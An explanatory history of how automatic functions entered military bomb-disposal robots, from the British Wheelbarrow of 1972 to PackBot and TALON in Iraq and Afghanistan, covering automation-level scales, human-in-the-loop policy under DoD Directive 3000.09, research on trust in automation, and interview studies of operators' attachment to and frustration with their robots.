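# How autonomy entered military ground robots and what their operators came to trust

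## What counts as autonomy and trust in a ground robot

A military ground robot, or unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), is a vehicle that moves on land with no one aboard, under remote control, its own control or a mix of the two. Armies now use UGVs to patrol, carry loads and sometimes fire weapons, but the robots became common through explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), the military work of finding bombs and making them safe. Early UGVs did only what an operator commanded. Engineers have since added functions that run without a command for each movement, and soldiers have had to work out how far to trust them.

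*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, includes a photograph of an ordinary explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) job. Sensors on a crewed vehicle have detected an improvised explosive device, a homemade bomb. A robot made by the American company Foster-Miller goes out to place a charge for a controlled detonation, while the crew's armoured truck stays well back. A person or a machine has to drive the robot, move its arm, see what is in front of it, identify the object, decide what to do about it and do it. In teleoperation, which means continuous remote control, a person does all of this from an operator control unit, a screen with hand controls.

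Engineers can automate any one of these tasks and leave the others alone. Software might fold the arm away at the press of a button while the operator still does all the driving. Another robot might drive itself to the bomb and then wait, unable to tell a bomb from other objects. "Autonomous robot" would be a poor description of either machine because it leaves out which function runs by itself and whose approval that function needs. The Board similarly defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing", and it advised against treating autonomy as an intrinsic property of a vehicle.

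An automatic function is one task that the robot carries out without step-by-step commands. A semi-autonomous robot performs some functions itself while a person commands the rest. That label covers both a robot whose only automatic function is backing out along its own track and one that keeps a gun trained on a moving person, so it is of little use without a list of the functions.

### Levels and stages

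Engineers have two standard ways of describing how much a machine does. The older one had nothing to do with land vehicles or weapons. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were reviewing how people control remote vehicles and mechanical arms under the sea, and they set out a scale of ten levels for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the wording that later writers usually give, it runs like this:

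1. The computer gives no help. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
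10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The important step is from level 5, where the machine does nothing if the operator is distracted, to level 6, where it goes ahead.

The scale describes choosing and acting clearly but barely covers seeing and identifying, which make up much of a bomb disposal job. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, high or low. Researchers use "degree of automation" for the combined measure of how many stages the machine performs and how much of each.

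Four functions that recur in the history of ground robots come out very differently on the stages.

| Function | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning when the radio signal drops | Machine | Machine | Machine, by a rule set beforehand | Machine |
| Driving to a point the operator has chosen | Machine | Machine | Person picks the destination, machine picks the route | Machine |
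| Marking a possible target on the screen | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Firing at a target the operator has selected | Person and machine | Person, often with machine help | Person | Machine, on command |

In the table's first row, a robot that has lost contact drives itself home. The machine performs all four stages, and nobody can approve or stop the movement because the link has failed. The function is tolerable because the robot only retraces some ground and stops. When a machine marks a target, it performs only the first two stages, but the mark can influence a decision to kill. The stages show how much work has moved from person to machine, but not how serious the machine's mistakes could be, so anyone using them has to judge that separately.

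The Defense Science Board went further and urged the Pentagon to abandon "levels of autonomy" altogether. It had reviewed many studies based on them and found them unhelpful to designers. One reason was that a vehicle can be at several levels at once, with a person approving some functions while the computer runs others, and that the mixture changes during a mission. The Foster-Miller robot, if fitted with automatic return, would be at level 1 for its arm and somewhere above level 6 for the drive home. The Board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write an essay on the "myths" of autonomous systems, one of which is that autonomy is a single quantity that a machine has more or less of.

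This objection applies mainly to grading whole vehicles. It is much weaker against using the scale to rate one function at one moment, and Sheridan and Verplank's levels remain useful for that. The Board's other objection, that such taxonomies draw attention to the computer and away from the joint work of computer and operator, is harder to answer. Splitting the task into stages does not solve this problem, because two robots with identical entries in the table can still differ in whether their operators notice a fault.

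### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers use different terms for approval. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means that the machine needs no further human intervention. Level 5 on the ten-level scale is a human in the loop, and level 6 is roughly a human on the loop. Being on the loop helps only if the person has time to step in and enough situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening around the robot, what it means and what is likely to come next.

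In US policy these phrases apply to weapons. The governing document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. Its categories depend on the operator's part in selecting and engaging targets more than on how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons whose operators can override them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). So a gun that selects and fires on targets while a soldier supervises it with a stop button is an autonomous weapon in American terms, even though a human is on the loop. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the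 directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement.

Signal loss shows why the function matters more than the vehicle. Few people would object if an unarmed robot drove itself home when its radio failed. But an earlier version of the Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that, if communications were lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The same robot could carry both functions, and losing the link would then start the drive home while the weapon remained limited to the targets already selected.

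These terms are not settled, and there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, extends the Board's point about functions beyond the vehicle. It argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets, as well as the drone or munition that delivers the force.

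### Trust, and what people do with it

The standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that brought together research on trust between people and on automation. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of handing work over to the machine, and a person may rely on a machine more or less than they trust it.

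Another of the Board's photographs shows a technician in a protective suit walking up to check a culvert for a bomb, because someone has put a cement block in front of it to keep robots out. The technician could not rely on the robot that day, however much they trusted it. Lee and See give more ordinary reasons for this gap between trust and reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic function and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

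A widely used definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See prefer to define trust as an attitude because willingness and behaviour also depend on workload, situation awareness and self-confidence. A researcher who measures trust by counting how often soldiers switch on a function is therefore measuring these other factors too. The distinction matters in bomb disposal, where an operator may have orders to send the robot first whether or not he or she trusts it.

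Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Lee and See refine this idea with two more terms, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates good performance from bad. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the machine's capability barely changes the operator's opinion of it. Specificity is whether the operator trusts the right part of the machine at the right time. An operator with specific trust might let the robot drive itself down a dry road, take over in rubble, and ignore its object detector in both places. If a robot has several automatic functions of uneven quality, a single opinion of the whole robot will be wrong for at least one of them.

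Researchers mostly follow Parasuraman and Riley (1997) in describing how reliance goes wrong. Misuse, or over-reliance, is using an aid when one should doubt it. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automatic navigation failed. Disuse, or under-reliance, is ignoring an aid that would help, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, used both terms, so the Army had this vocabulary before it took robots into Iraq.

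Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of under-reliance, and bomb detectors are prone to them because bombs are rare. Suppose that one roadside object in 1,000 is a bomb, and that a detector catches 99% of bombs but also sounds for 5% of harmless objects. Over 1,000 objects, it will give about one true alarm and 50 false ones. A soldier would be right to conclude that the alarm is nearly always wrong, but may still die from ignoring it. Whoever sets the alarm threshold has to start from how rare bombs are, and Parasuraman and Riley note that designers often do not.

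Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which people tend to follow an automated cue instead of checking for themselves. It leads to two kinds of error. If the software marks a harmless box as a bomb and the operator blows it up without checking, the operator has acted on a false alarm. If the software marks nothing and the operator stops searching, the operator misses whatever the software missed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the problem as a serious one for military uses of AI, where a wrong cue can lead to someone's death. How often people make these errors, and under what conditions, is a question for experiments.

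### Trust in what?

A soldier who tells an interviewer "I trust the robot" could mean several things, including trust in the machine's tracks, arm and software, or trust in its radio link. The link may fail behind a concrete wall even when the robot works perfectly, so an operator who refuses to send the robot round a corner may still trust the machine.

Trust in the maker is another kind of trust. Lee and See separate three kinds of information on which people base trust in automation: its performance so far, the process by which it works, and its purpose, meaning whether people are using it as its designers intended. Judging purpose depends heavily on whether the designers have told the operator what they intended. In the wars of the 2000s, that communication was often poor. The Defense Science Board found that troops often first learned to use autonomous systems in combat, and that they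 used many of them in ways the developers had not foreseen. This ingenuity impressed the Board, but it also meant that the maker's assurances covered only some of the machines' uses.

Operators' confidence in their own skill is also distinct from trust in the machine, though it affects reliance just as much. A very good driver may leave automatic driving off while thinking it completely reliable, and a poor driver may turn it on despite misgivings.

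Affection for a robot is also different from trust in it. An operator can be fond of a robot and still know exactly which slope will tip it over, and grief over a wrecked robot is poor evidence that its operator would have let it drive itself. The two are not completely separate, because Lee and See regard an attitude as partly a matter of feeling, and liking a machine could well affect a person's estimate of it.

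### Whether anyone weighed the whole

Parasuraman and Riley add a fourth term, abuse, to use, misuse and disuse. Abuse is when designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for its effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever the automation leaves over. The Defense Science Board described something similar in 2012. It found that developers had added autonomy without explicitly considering the consequences for the overall system, and that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed the formal test process under the pressure of the wars.

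The main conclusion of the same report was the opposite complaint, that the US military used too little autonomy. Its examples of proven but neglected functions include driving or flying to set points and returning automatically when communications are lost. The Board put part of the blame on operators who did not trust the systems to work as intended. The two complaints are compatible, since an army can adopt a function late and still adopt it carelessly, but they make it harder to argue that autonomy simply crept in. Much of the Board's evidence of harm also comes from systems other than ground robots, including the Predator drone and the Patriot air defence missile, which differ from a small tracked robot with a person standing a few hundred metres away.

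It is still unclear whether autonomy entered ground robots in small steps that nobody assessed as a whole, and whether human oversight kept up. Answering these questions would require knowing not only which functions were automated, but also who asked for each one, who tested it alongside the functions already on board, and whether the operator could still see enough, soon enough, to stop it.

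## Remote-controlled bomb disposal robots, 1972 to 2003

The British Army's Wheelbarrow robot, which entered service in Northern Ireland in late August 1972, acted only on command. *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015), a Cranfield University thesis, reports that when troops deployed there in 1969, one or two people still tackled each bomb by hand, much as in the nineteenth century. The Provisional IRA then began an intensive bombing campaign. The Army needed the robot because bombs had killed eight of its disposal operators between January 1971 and August 1972.

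The figure of eight comes from a letter in Hansard (1998), the record of British parliamentary debates, by a retired bomb disposal officer who had served in Belfast in 1972. A Member of Parliament read it out while pressing the government to reward the Wheelbarrow's inventor, so it is favourable to him, but it is also the fullest account of what the machine was for.

### The Wheelbarrow

In early 1972 operators received Pigstick, a tool that uses an explosive charge to drive a jet of water into a bomb and break up its circuitry. It worked well, but only with the muzzle within three inches of the bomb, so somebody still had to walk up and place it. Bombers noticed this and began to set timers to run out at about the moment an operator would arrive. They also turned to car bombs, against which Pigstick was almost useless. The Army dealt with the timers by making operators wait a long time before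 approaching. This protected the operators, but nearly all the hand-delivered bombs then exploded.

Nobody had a good way to deal with the car bombs. Moving a car just ten metres could mean a few broken windows instead of major structural damage. Various agencies built machines to do this, but according to the letter, all of them were impractical outside a workshop.

Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller, who tested guns at an Army vehicle establishment in Chertsey, heard about the problem in passing from the Army's chief bomb disposal officer in Northern Ireland. Two years earlier, to avoid mowing a large lawn himself, Miller had tied a petrol mower to a central post with a long rope. He chose the post's thickness so that each lap wound in enough rope to bring the 14-inch mower 12 inches closer to the centre. For the bomb problem, he adapted an electric garden machine from a local firm. RAF Museum's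 *Remotec Wheelbarrow Mk.7* identifies this machine as a powered three-wheeled wheelbarrow. The mower was the more automatic of the two, since it could go round with nobody steering.

The Wheelbarrow's first task was to tow suspect cars. An operator drove it up to the car, used it to attach a tow rope and pulled the car to a safer place. *PACKHORSE VEHICLE GRAB*, a silent film from 1972 in the Imperial War Museums catalogue, shows a three-wheeled remote-controlled prototype towing a Ford Anglia backwards and placing a charge under its chassis. The catalogue does not use the name Wheelbarrow, but the machine and its job match.

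Towing still left a live bomb in the car, so Miller designed attachments that let the robot carry a disruptive weapon to the car, position it and withdraw. A mounting for Pigstick followed, which let operators attack a hand-delivered bomb within minutes of arriving. Tracks soon replaced the wheels. Mentiplay's *Purchase of robots 'insurance premium'* reported that by 1978 New Zealand's army had bought about nine of the Mark VII, a tracked model with closed-circuit television and grappling arms. By then the Wheelbarrow had much more equipment than Miller's barrow, but the operator still controlled all of it.

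Standing Well Back's *Historical ROVs*, by the former bomb disposal operator Roger Davies, traces remote-controlled land vehicles to two French tracked machines of 1915, and Germany built thousands of its small Goliath vehicles in the Second World War. These were demolition weapons that carried explosives to a target. Early models of the Wheelbarrow also delivered explosive charges as often as disabling tools, according to Standing Well Back's *Goliath*, but its operators wanted to prevent an explosion if they could and to get the machine back.

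It is less clear who asked for the Wheelbarrow. A Ministry of Defence committee repeatedly refused Miller an award, partly because it thought he had been meeting an official requirement as part of his job. A brigadier who had headed the trials division replied that nobody ever gave Miller a formal order. Both sides still traced the machine to a need that operators in Northern Ireland had encountered. It developed in small steps, with each attachment dealing with a problem that the previous one had left, but none of these steps took a decision away from the operator.

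### How many lives it saved

After the Wheelbarrow arrived, three operators died in the 16 months from September 1972 to December 1973, compared with eight in the previous 20 months. The rate fell from about 0.4 deaths a month to 0.2. With so few deaths, chance alone could explain the change. If the danger had stayed the same and the deaths were independent, a drop at least this large would occur about one time in five.

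Operators were also changing their methods. Pigstick had arrived months before the robot, and the waiting rule also kept people away from timed bombs. The Cranfield thesis examines each incident that killed a member of a bomb disposal team in Northern Ireland. Twenty died in all, most of them in the early 1970s. The thesis argues that the most important changes were conceptual, as teams turned the lessons of those deaths into principles and rules and learned to outthink the bombers. The letter in Parliament gives the Wheelbarrow a major role but says that it is impossible to credit the machine alone.

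According to the same letter, operators lost more than 400 Wheelbarrows between 1972 and 1978, including exported ones, and in many of these cases the loss can be assumed to have saved a life. Some losses surely did, but the total is not a count of lives saved, because operators will send a robot to places where they would never have walked, and without one they could often have kept to the waiting rule and let the bomb go off. The losses are better evidence that the robot took over the approach, the most dangerous part of the job.

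The robot did not take over every task. New Zealand's operators kept their armoured suits, and the officer in charge called the robot "one club in a golf bag". The operators worked in pairs joined by a telephone line, so that one could record every move the other made and, if a move proved fatal, know not to repeat it.

### The teleoperation loop

The operator drives such a machine by watching a screen and pushing a joystick. The control unit converts each push into a signal and sends it by radio or cable, and electronics on the robot turn the signal into motor speeds. As the robot moves, its camera sends a new view to the screen. The operator compares this view with the intended movement and pushes the stick again. The operator has to make every correction, and the quality of the picture and the connection limits how accurate those corrections can be.

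A camera with a 60-degree field of view shows only a sixth of the robot's surroundings, and an operator in a truck cannot glance sideways or feel the ground start to tilt. A wider lens shows more but distorts the image. In *PackBot*, Yamauchi, an engineer at the American robot maker iRobot, describes a test in an office building where the wide-angle driving camera distorted the square corners where two corridors met, while a laser scanner on the same robot showed them clearly in an overhead view.

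Depth is even harder to judge from a single flat image, because a 10-centimetre-wide pipe one metre away looks as wide as a 20-centimetre-wide pipe two metres away. An operator placing Pigstick within three inches of a bomb had to judge that distance from the screen.

Delay matters most when the robot is moving fast. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, a very brisk walk, and the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator's screen and a command takes another quarter of a second to get back. After a hole comes into the camera's view, the robot will travel at least a metre before it receives a command to stop.

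- The robot travels 0.5 metres before the hole appears on the screen.
- If the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react, it travels another 1.4 metres.
- It travels a last 0.5 metres while the stop command is on its way.

The robot travels 2.4 metres before it begins to brake, and delay in the link alone accounts for one of those metres. If the hole is only two metres away when it comes into view, the robot falls in. A more skilful operator could have prevented this only by driving more slowly.

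For fine work, the operator would have to drive much more slowly, at 15 centimetres per second or less, to keep the robot from travelling more than three inches during the same half-second delay. The later Wheelbarrow Mark 9 has a slow gear for precise positioning and a fast one that reaches 5 kilometres per hour, according to Pioneer's *KEEPING DANGER AT BAY*. Half a second is only an example, because the delay depends on how the video is sent. A cable carrying an ordinary television signal adds almost no delay, while compressing and sending digital video can add a good deal.

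The connection can also fail altogether. Radio has the longest range in the open, over a kilometre for the Mark 9, compared with 500 metres for optical fibre and 150 metres for ordinary cable. But operators most want to send robots into buildings, where concrete and steel weaken the signal. In Intersec's *Removing risk* (2016), one user said that earlier radio links had not been dependable enough in such places, and that technicians might then have had to go in wearing a bomb suit. Fibre gave them more freedom in and around buildings such as parking garages. But the robot has to trail the fibre round every corner, and the fibre can snag or break.

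When the link fails, the operator loses both the picture and the controls. A purely remote-controlled robot then cannot even reverse down the corridor it has just driven along, so the team has to send in a person or, if it has one, another robot.

All this meant that people had to learn to drive the robots. By the late 1990s the British Army had a simulator for training Wheelbarrow operators, which *Learn to use a Wheelbarrow* (Hollingum, 1998) describes.

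### PackBot and TALON

The best-known American robot of the next generation began as Urbie, short for "urban robot", a prototype first intended for military reconnaissance in cities. iRobot, two universities and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked on it under Tactical Mobile Robots, a programme funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. NASA says that soldiers could throw Urbie through a window and that it could survive a fall from a balcony. It could also climb several flights of stairs with no user control, using its sensors and vision software to find the stairs and stay in the middle of them.

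The military first deployed PackBot, Urbie's successor, to Afghanistan in July 2002, less than a year after rescue teams had sent small remote-controlled robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center to look for survivors. Jack Keane, the Army's second most senior general, had seen photographs of soldiers clearing Afghan caves with grappling hooks, a technique from the Second World War. He knew how much the military had spent on robots and wanted to know why the soldiers were not using them. The push to use robots therefore came from a senior commander, whereas the Wheelbarrow had begun with a problem that bomb disposal officers described.

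The troops received the PackBot Scout, the simplest model. It weighed 18 kilograms and stood less than 20 centimetres high, so a soldier could carry it up a mountain to a cave mouth. Its cameras were in a fixed head. It could reach 14 kilometres per hour on open ground, at which speed it would travel nearly two metres during half a second of delay. The soldiers had never trained with the robots, but according to NASA's account, a celebration of its own technology, they were quickly won over.

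Bomb disposal came next, when a PackBot with a two-metre arm went to Iraq. Technicians used it to reach and disrupt homemade bombs. In November 2003 iRobot also delivered four PackBots with chemical and radiation sensors, after six weeks of development. The operator watched the sensor readings on the same screen used for driving. These robots carried spools of optical fibre, so the operator could control them without radio.

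Foster-Miller's TALON did much the same work in Iraq as a larger tracked robot that technicians could control from inside their vehicle. *How many robots does it take?* (Aylward, 2018), an article for the US Army, counts TALON among the first systems that let soldiers disarm bombs from a distance. That can only be true of American soldiers, since British operators had been doing it for three decades. Aylward also describes a drawback of buying different robots as needs arose, which the Army went on to do by the thousand. A soldier who moved to a unit with another model had to learn the controls from scratch, and much of the skill that made remote driving safe did not carry over.

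### What the operator had to trust

While driving by hand, these operators did not have to trust the robot's judgement. They had to trust their own skill at the controls, and that the motors would respond to the joystick, the picture was current, the radio link would hold and the disruptor would fire only on command. They could check most of this by driving the robot around the truck before sending it out, since a weak motor or a frozen picture is usually obvious quickly. Calibrated trust, in Lee and See's terms, was therefore fairly easy to reach, except in the link, because a radio that works perfectly beside the truck may fail in a stairwell.

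Remote control is level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, meaning that a person decides and does everything. The operator therefore had as much control as the link allowed, but could still lack situation awareness. An operator who commanded a robot's every movement could still reverse it off a ledge that the camera did not cover.

Some officers, however, preferred simpler machines. In the 1970s, New Zealand's officers preferred the Wheelbarrow to two British robots that were more complicated. Decades later, a British lieutenant-colonel, Andy Stevens, told Shephard (2011) that the basic idea of using these robots had not changed since Northern Ireland, and recommended studying designs that were "really simple" and still adaptable.

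Some of the problems with teleoperation come from the distance between the operator and the robot, and neither training nor a tougher chassis removes them. iRobot was already working on one remedy in a research project called Wayfarer, where its engineers were adapting an obstacle avoidance system. The robot keeps a short-lived map of nearby obstacles, tests several possible paths against it and takes the one that stays clear for longest, slowing down where space is tight. It makes these checks on board, so a slow radio link doesn't increase its stopping distance.

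## Operators' attachment to their robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

Obstacle avoidance was still a research project when the US military began to buy ground robots in large numbers, so operators in Iraq and Afghanistan drove them almost entirely by hand. Many operators named their robots, and in at least one case troops held a funeral for a robot that a bomb had destroyed. Some press coverage suggested that soldiers loved their robots and would take risks to save them. In longer interviews, operators described affection for the robots but also complained a good deal.

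### From 22 robots to 5,000

The yearly totals for the two wars appear in the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *NDIA Briefing* (2007), a set of slides from the military office that supplied and repaired the robots.

| Year | Robots | What the office recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 22 | Afghanistan: 12 PackBots, 6 MATILDAs (another small tracked robot) and 4 Mini Flails (mine-clearing machines), with no support |
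| 2004 | 162 | Five makers, a focus on bomb disposal and the beginnings of a repair facility |
| 2005 | 1,800 | Mine-clearing and security work as well as bomb disposal |
| 2006 | 4,000 | Use by engineers and infantry, and training before deployment |
| 2007 | 5,000 | A study of uses for special forces |

In April 2004 the Pentagon had about 70 bomb disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Route Fifty's *DOD seeks to expand its robot force* (2004). It was about to buy 163 more for around $18 million, or roughly $110,000 each. Officials hoped to narrow five models to one or two after soldiers had assessed them, but no single company could build that many robots, so the military ended up with five suppliers.

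Peter Singer, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, gave a higher count in *Robots at War* (2009), an excerpt from his book *Wired for War*. He wrote that American forces went into Iraq in 2003 with no ground robots, had 2,400 by the end of 2005 and might have as many as 12,000 by the end of 2008. That projection is hard to reconcile with Aylward's figure of more than 7,000 robots bought by the Army over more than a decade, although the other services bought some too.

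The project office also recorded that robots went on 30,000 missions in Iraq in 2006, in which troops found and cleared 11,100 homemade bombs. By the end of the year, 150 robots were beyond repair, one for every 200 missions. Over the same period, repair teams carried out about 16,000 repairs, more than a hundred for each robot lost.

Singer writes that a bomb disposal team typically answered more than 600 calls in a tour. At the average loss rate, that team would lose about three robots. The estimate is rough because the office did not separate bomb disposal from other missions, but operators clearly dealt with broken robots far more often than with destroyed ones.

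### Sergeant Talon and Scooby-Doo

The best-known stories come from *Bots on The Ground* (Garreau, 2007), a feature article in *The Washington Post*. One bomb disposal company called its TALON "Sgt. Talon", promoted it to staff sergeant and gave it three "purple hearts", after the medal for wounded soldiers. Another team had a robot made from parts of other robots. They named it Frankenstein and decorated it with the badge that bomb disposal soldiers wear. Some soldiers taped a magazine picture of a woman to their robot's antenna and called the robot something like Cheryl. Near the Tigris, operators put a fishing rod in a robot's claw and went to sit in the shade.

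Ted Bogosh, a Marine who had run a robot repair shop near Baghdad, told Garreau about a technician who brought in the remains of a robot named Scooby-Doo in a small box. The biggest piece was the head, which held the camera and had the robot's record painted on the side. The technician was visibly upset and wanted Scooby-Doo back, not a new robot.

Named witnesses gave these accounts, and there is little reason to doubt them. But Garreau was collecting striking cases of people bonding with machines, including toy pets and a talking car navigation system, and he did not try to find out how common the behaviour was. Bogosh also met operators at an unusual moment, and he would have had little to tell about a technician who lost a robot and readily accepted a replacement.

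Retelling may have exaggerated these stories. *Band of Brothers* (2009), a blog post by emdinger195 that relays remarks by Singer, describes Scooby-Doo's operator arriving with tears in his eyes. The post also claims that a bomb disposal soldier ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. The soldier is anonymous, and a blog's version of an analyst's anecdote is weak evidence that soldiers risked their lives out of affection for their robots.

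Singer tells the story of a PackBot's loss as a bereavement. He describes a bomb killing a team's bravest member, the flight back to base with the remains and the commander's letter that night, and only then tells the reader that the "soldier" was a 42-pound robot. But the commander was also plainly relieved, thanking the manufacturer, iRobot, in the letter and writing that "when a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother".

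Defense Media Network's *U.S. Marine Corps Unmanned Systems Expand and Evolve* reports that a commander who wanted to move some small robots from the Marines to an Army unit was told he "did not want to get between a Marine and his robot". This often-repeated remark is also weak evidence of attachment, because the robots were in short supply and any unit would fight to keep scarce equipment that saved lives.

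### Carpenter's interviews

The most detailed evidence is in Julie Carpenter's *The Quiet Professional* (2013), a University of Washington doctoral dissertation. Carpenter interviewed 23 American EOD personnel, 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49. Fifteen had served in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marine Corps. They had served for an average of 13 years, and none was an officer.

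Carpenter recruited participants in 2011 through Facebook and LinkedIn groups, emails to military units, and flyers in veterans' hospitals and in coffee shops near bases. She offered $35 for about an hour. Volunteers had to have trained with robots and worked with them in the field for some time, and she excluded people whose only experience was with drones or fully autonomous robots. Everyone she recruited came from the bomb disposal community, although she had not planned to study it alone. Her first contact belonged to that community, and asking participants to suggest others was the most productive way to recruit.

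Each person first answered a 12-item questionnaire about their background, service and earlier experience of robots. Carpenter then interviewed each one for about 40 minutes, nine in coffee shops and 14 over Skype. She asked 12 set questions and followed up on whatever seemed interesting. One question asked for a story about robots that had stuck in the person's mind, and another asked how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. She had everyone define a robot on the questionnaire and again at the end of the interview, to see whether the interview had changed their answer.

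Carpenter and a fellow doctoral student separately labelled each passage of the transcripts, starting from 38 codes based on earlier research into human-robot teams. They compared their labels, revised the codes and went through the transcripts again, grouping related passages into broad themes. Two serving EOD members then checked the findings. One, a team leader, asked her to soften his own remark that "you always have problems" with robots to say that you *can* have them.

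Interviews can reveal how people think about a machine, but they are a poor way to measure how many people think that way. Carpenter describes her findings as relationships and "not empirical certainties", and notes that her sample was too small to compare the services. She could not watch the teams at work, so her findings depend on what operators chose to tell her. Recruitment was also difficult because some volunteers deployed before she could interview them.

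The interviews could overstate or understate operators' attachment to their robots. Asking for memorable stories will tend to bring out accounts of robots destroyed on dangerous missions rather than ones that sat unused. But bomb disposal technicians may play down their feelings. Paul Varian, who had worked with them in Iraq, told Garreau that they avoid showing any sign of weakness.

### What a teammate had that a robot did not

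Carpenter's first main finding was that the operators had similar ideas about what made a good human teammate. They described these ideas without her asking, and the similarity led her to call them a Human-Human Interaction Model. The model consists of shared beliefs about the work, the value the operators placed on one another and the habits that kept them alive. Trust is one part of the model, and the other parts help to explain where it came from.

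The EOD technicians had all graduated from the same school. Roy, an Air Force sergeant, started a preliminary course with 30 people, and three of them eventually graduated. Hector, who had transferred from the Army's engineers, approved of the high failure rate because a likeable person who could not do the work might get somebody killed. Anyone with an EOD badge had passed a test that the others respected, and the technicians spoke of one another as family.

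They also talked constantly. Simon, a Marine with long experience, said he would propose a way to tackle a device, and the other three would agree or object before he went ahead. They remembered what worked and tried to understand what failed. Jed, a senior Navy operator, said that when a team returned from a job, the others would ask what they had done and what they might have missed before the joking began.

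Operators rarely described robots in these terms. A TALON could not object to a bad plan, point out a wire the operator had overlooked or learn from yesterday's mistake. Carpenter concluded that the model of teamwork did not apply to the robots. This matters more for the study of trust than the names and funerals do, because these operators did not give robots a team member's credibility, even though a person who calls a robot a team member might be expected to.

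### A tool with a name

Nearly everyone Carpenter interviewed defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a device, both at the start of the interview and at the end. Yet many also talked about their own robots as something more. Carpenter called this the Robot Accommodation Dilemma, meaning that operators had not settled how to treat an object they knew was mechanical but that did a job in place of a person. Her book *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces*, which grew out of the dissertation, includes both findings.

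Some operators saw the robot as an extension of themselves. David, an Army sergeant, called it an extension of his hands. Simon said, partly joking, that you could tell the operator's attitude from the way the robot worked. This may well be true of a remote-controlled robot, since the operator controls its every movement.

Others had a mascot. Wade named his robot Fido because he looked after it like a dog, keeping it clean, charged and safely stowed. He had a hard-headed reason for this, which was that if anything happened to the robot, the next trip to the bomb would be his. A colleague called Edison wrote "Ed" on his own robot's arm. (All these names are pseudonyms, for robots as well as people, because Carpenter disguised anything that could identify a participant.)

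A few operators treated their robots more like people. Brady's team had a TALON called Elly, and he would coax it with "C'mon honey" while taking a bomb apart. He washed the robot down after missions and described robots as almost part of the family. Connor's team slept in their truck five or six nights a week, with the robot in the centre aisle. Their youngest member named it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle up to. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on a name for its replacement, choosing from the names of film stars and musicians.

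Operators often joked about their robots, so it is hard to know how seriously to take their expressions of attachment. Ben told Carpenter about a friend whose robot had been caught in an explosion. The next day, a sign outside had the friend's name and the question "Why did you kill me?" Ben said he felt a sense of loss when something happened to a robot, but nowhere near what he would feel if a friend were wounded. The Army also encouraged this way of talking about robots. In a 2010 recruitment video that Carpenter describes, a sergeant introduces a TALON as the fourth member of his three-man team.

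Jed's account of losing a robot shows how quickly an operator's feelings could shift. He was angry somebody had blown it up, partly because he was now one step closer to having to get out of the truck. He also felt a little melancholy about a robot that had "given its life". Then he called it just a machine and said he was happy the bomb had hit the robot and not the team, before finishing with "Poor little fella."

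### Spinning in circles

By contrast, Aaron, an Army sergeant, said the most common feelings toward robots were anger and frustration. His robots often lost their radio signal, and occasionally one driving towards a bomb would start to spin in circles for no reason he could find.

Sarah, also in the Army, described losing the signal for two or three seconds and being disoriented when the picture came back. She had learned to stop, take a breath, turn the cameras until she knew where the robot was, and start again. Mino, of the Air Force, never had much confidence in his robot, which ran out of battery or swerved out of control and hit the wall. Jeremy liked robots a lot and credited them with saving many lives. But he said they sometimes got stuck or tangled in the tubing that sets off an explosive charge, and then a person had to walk out and free them.

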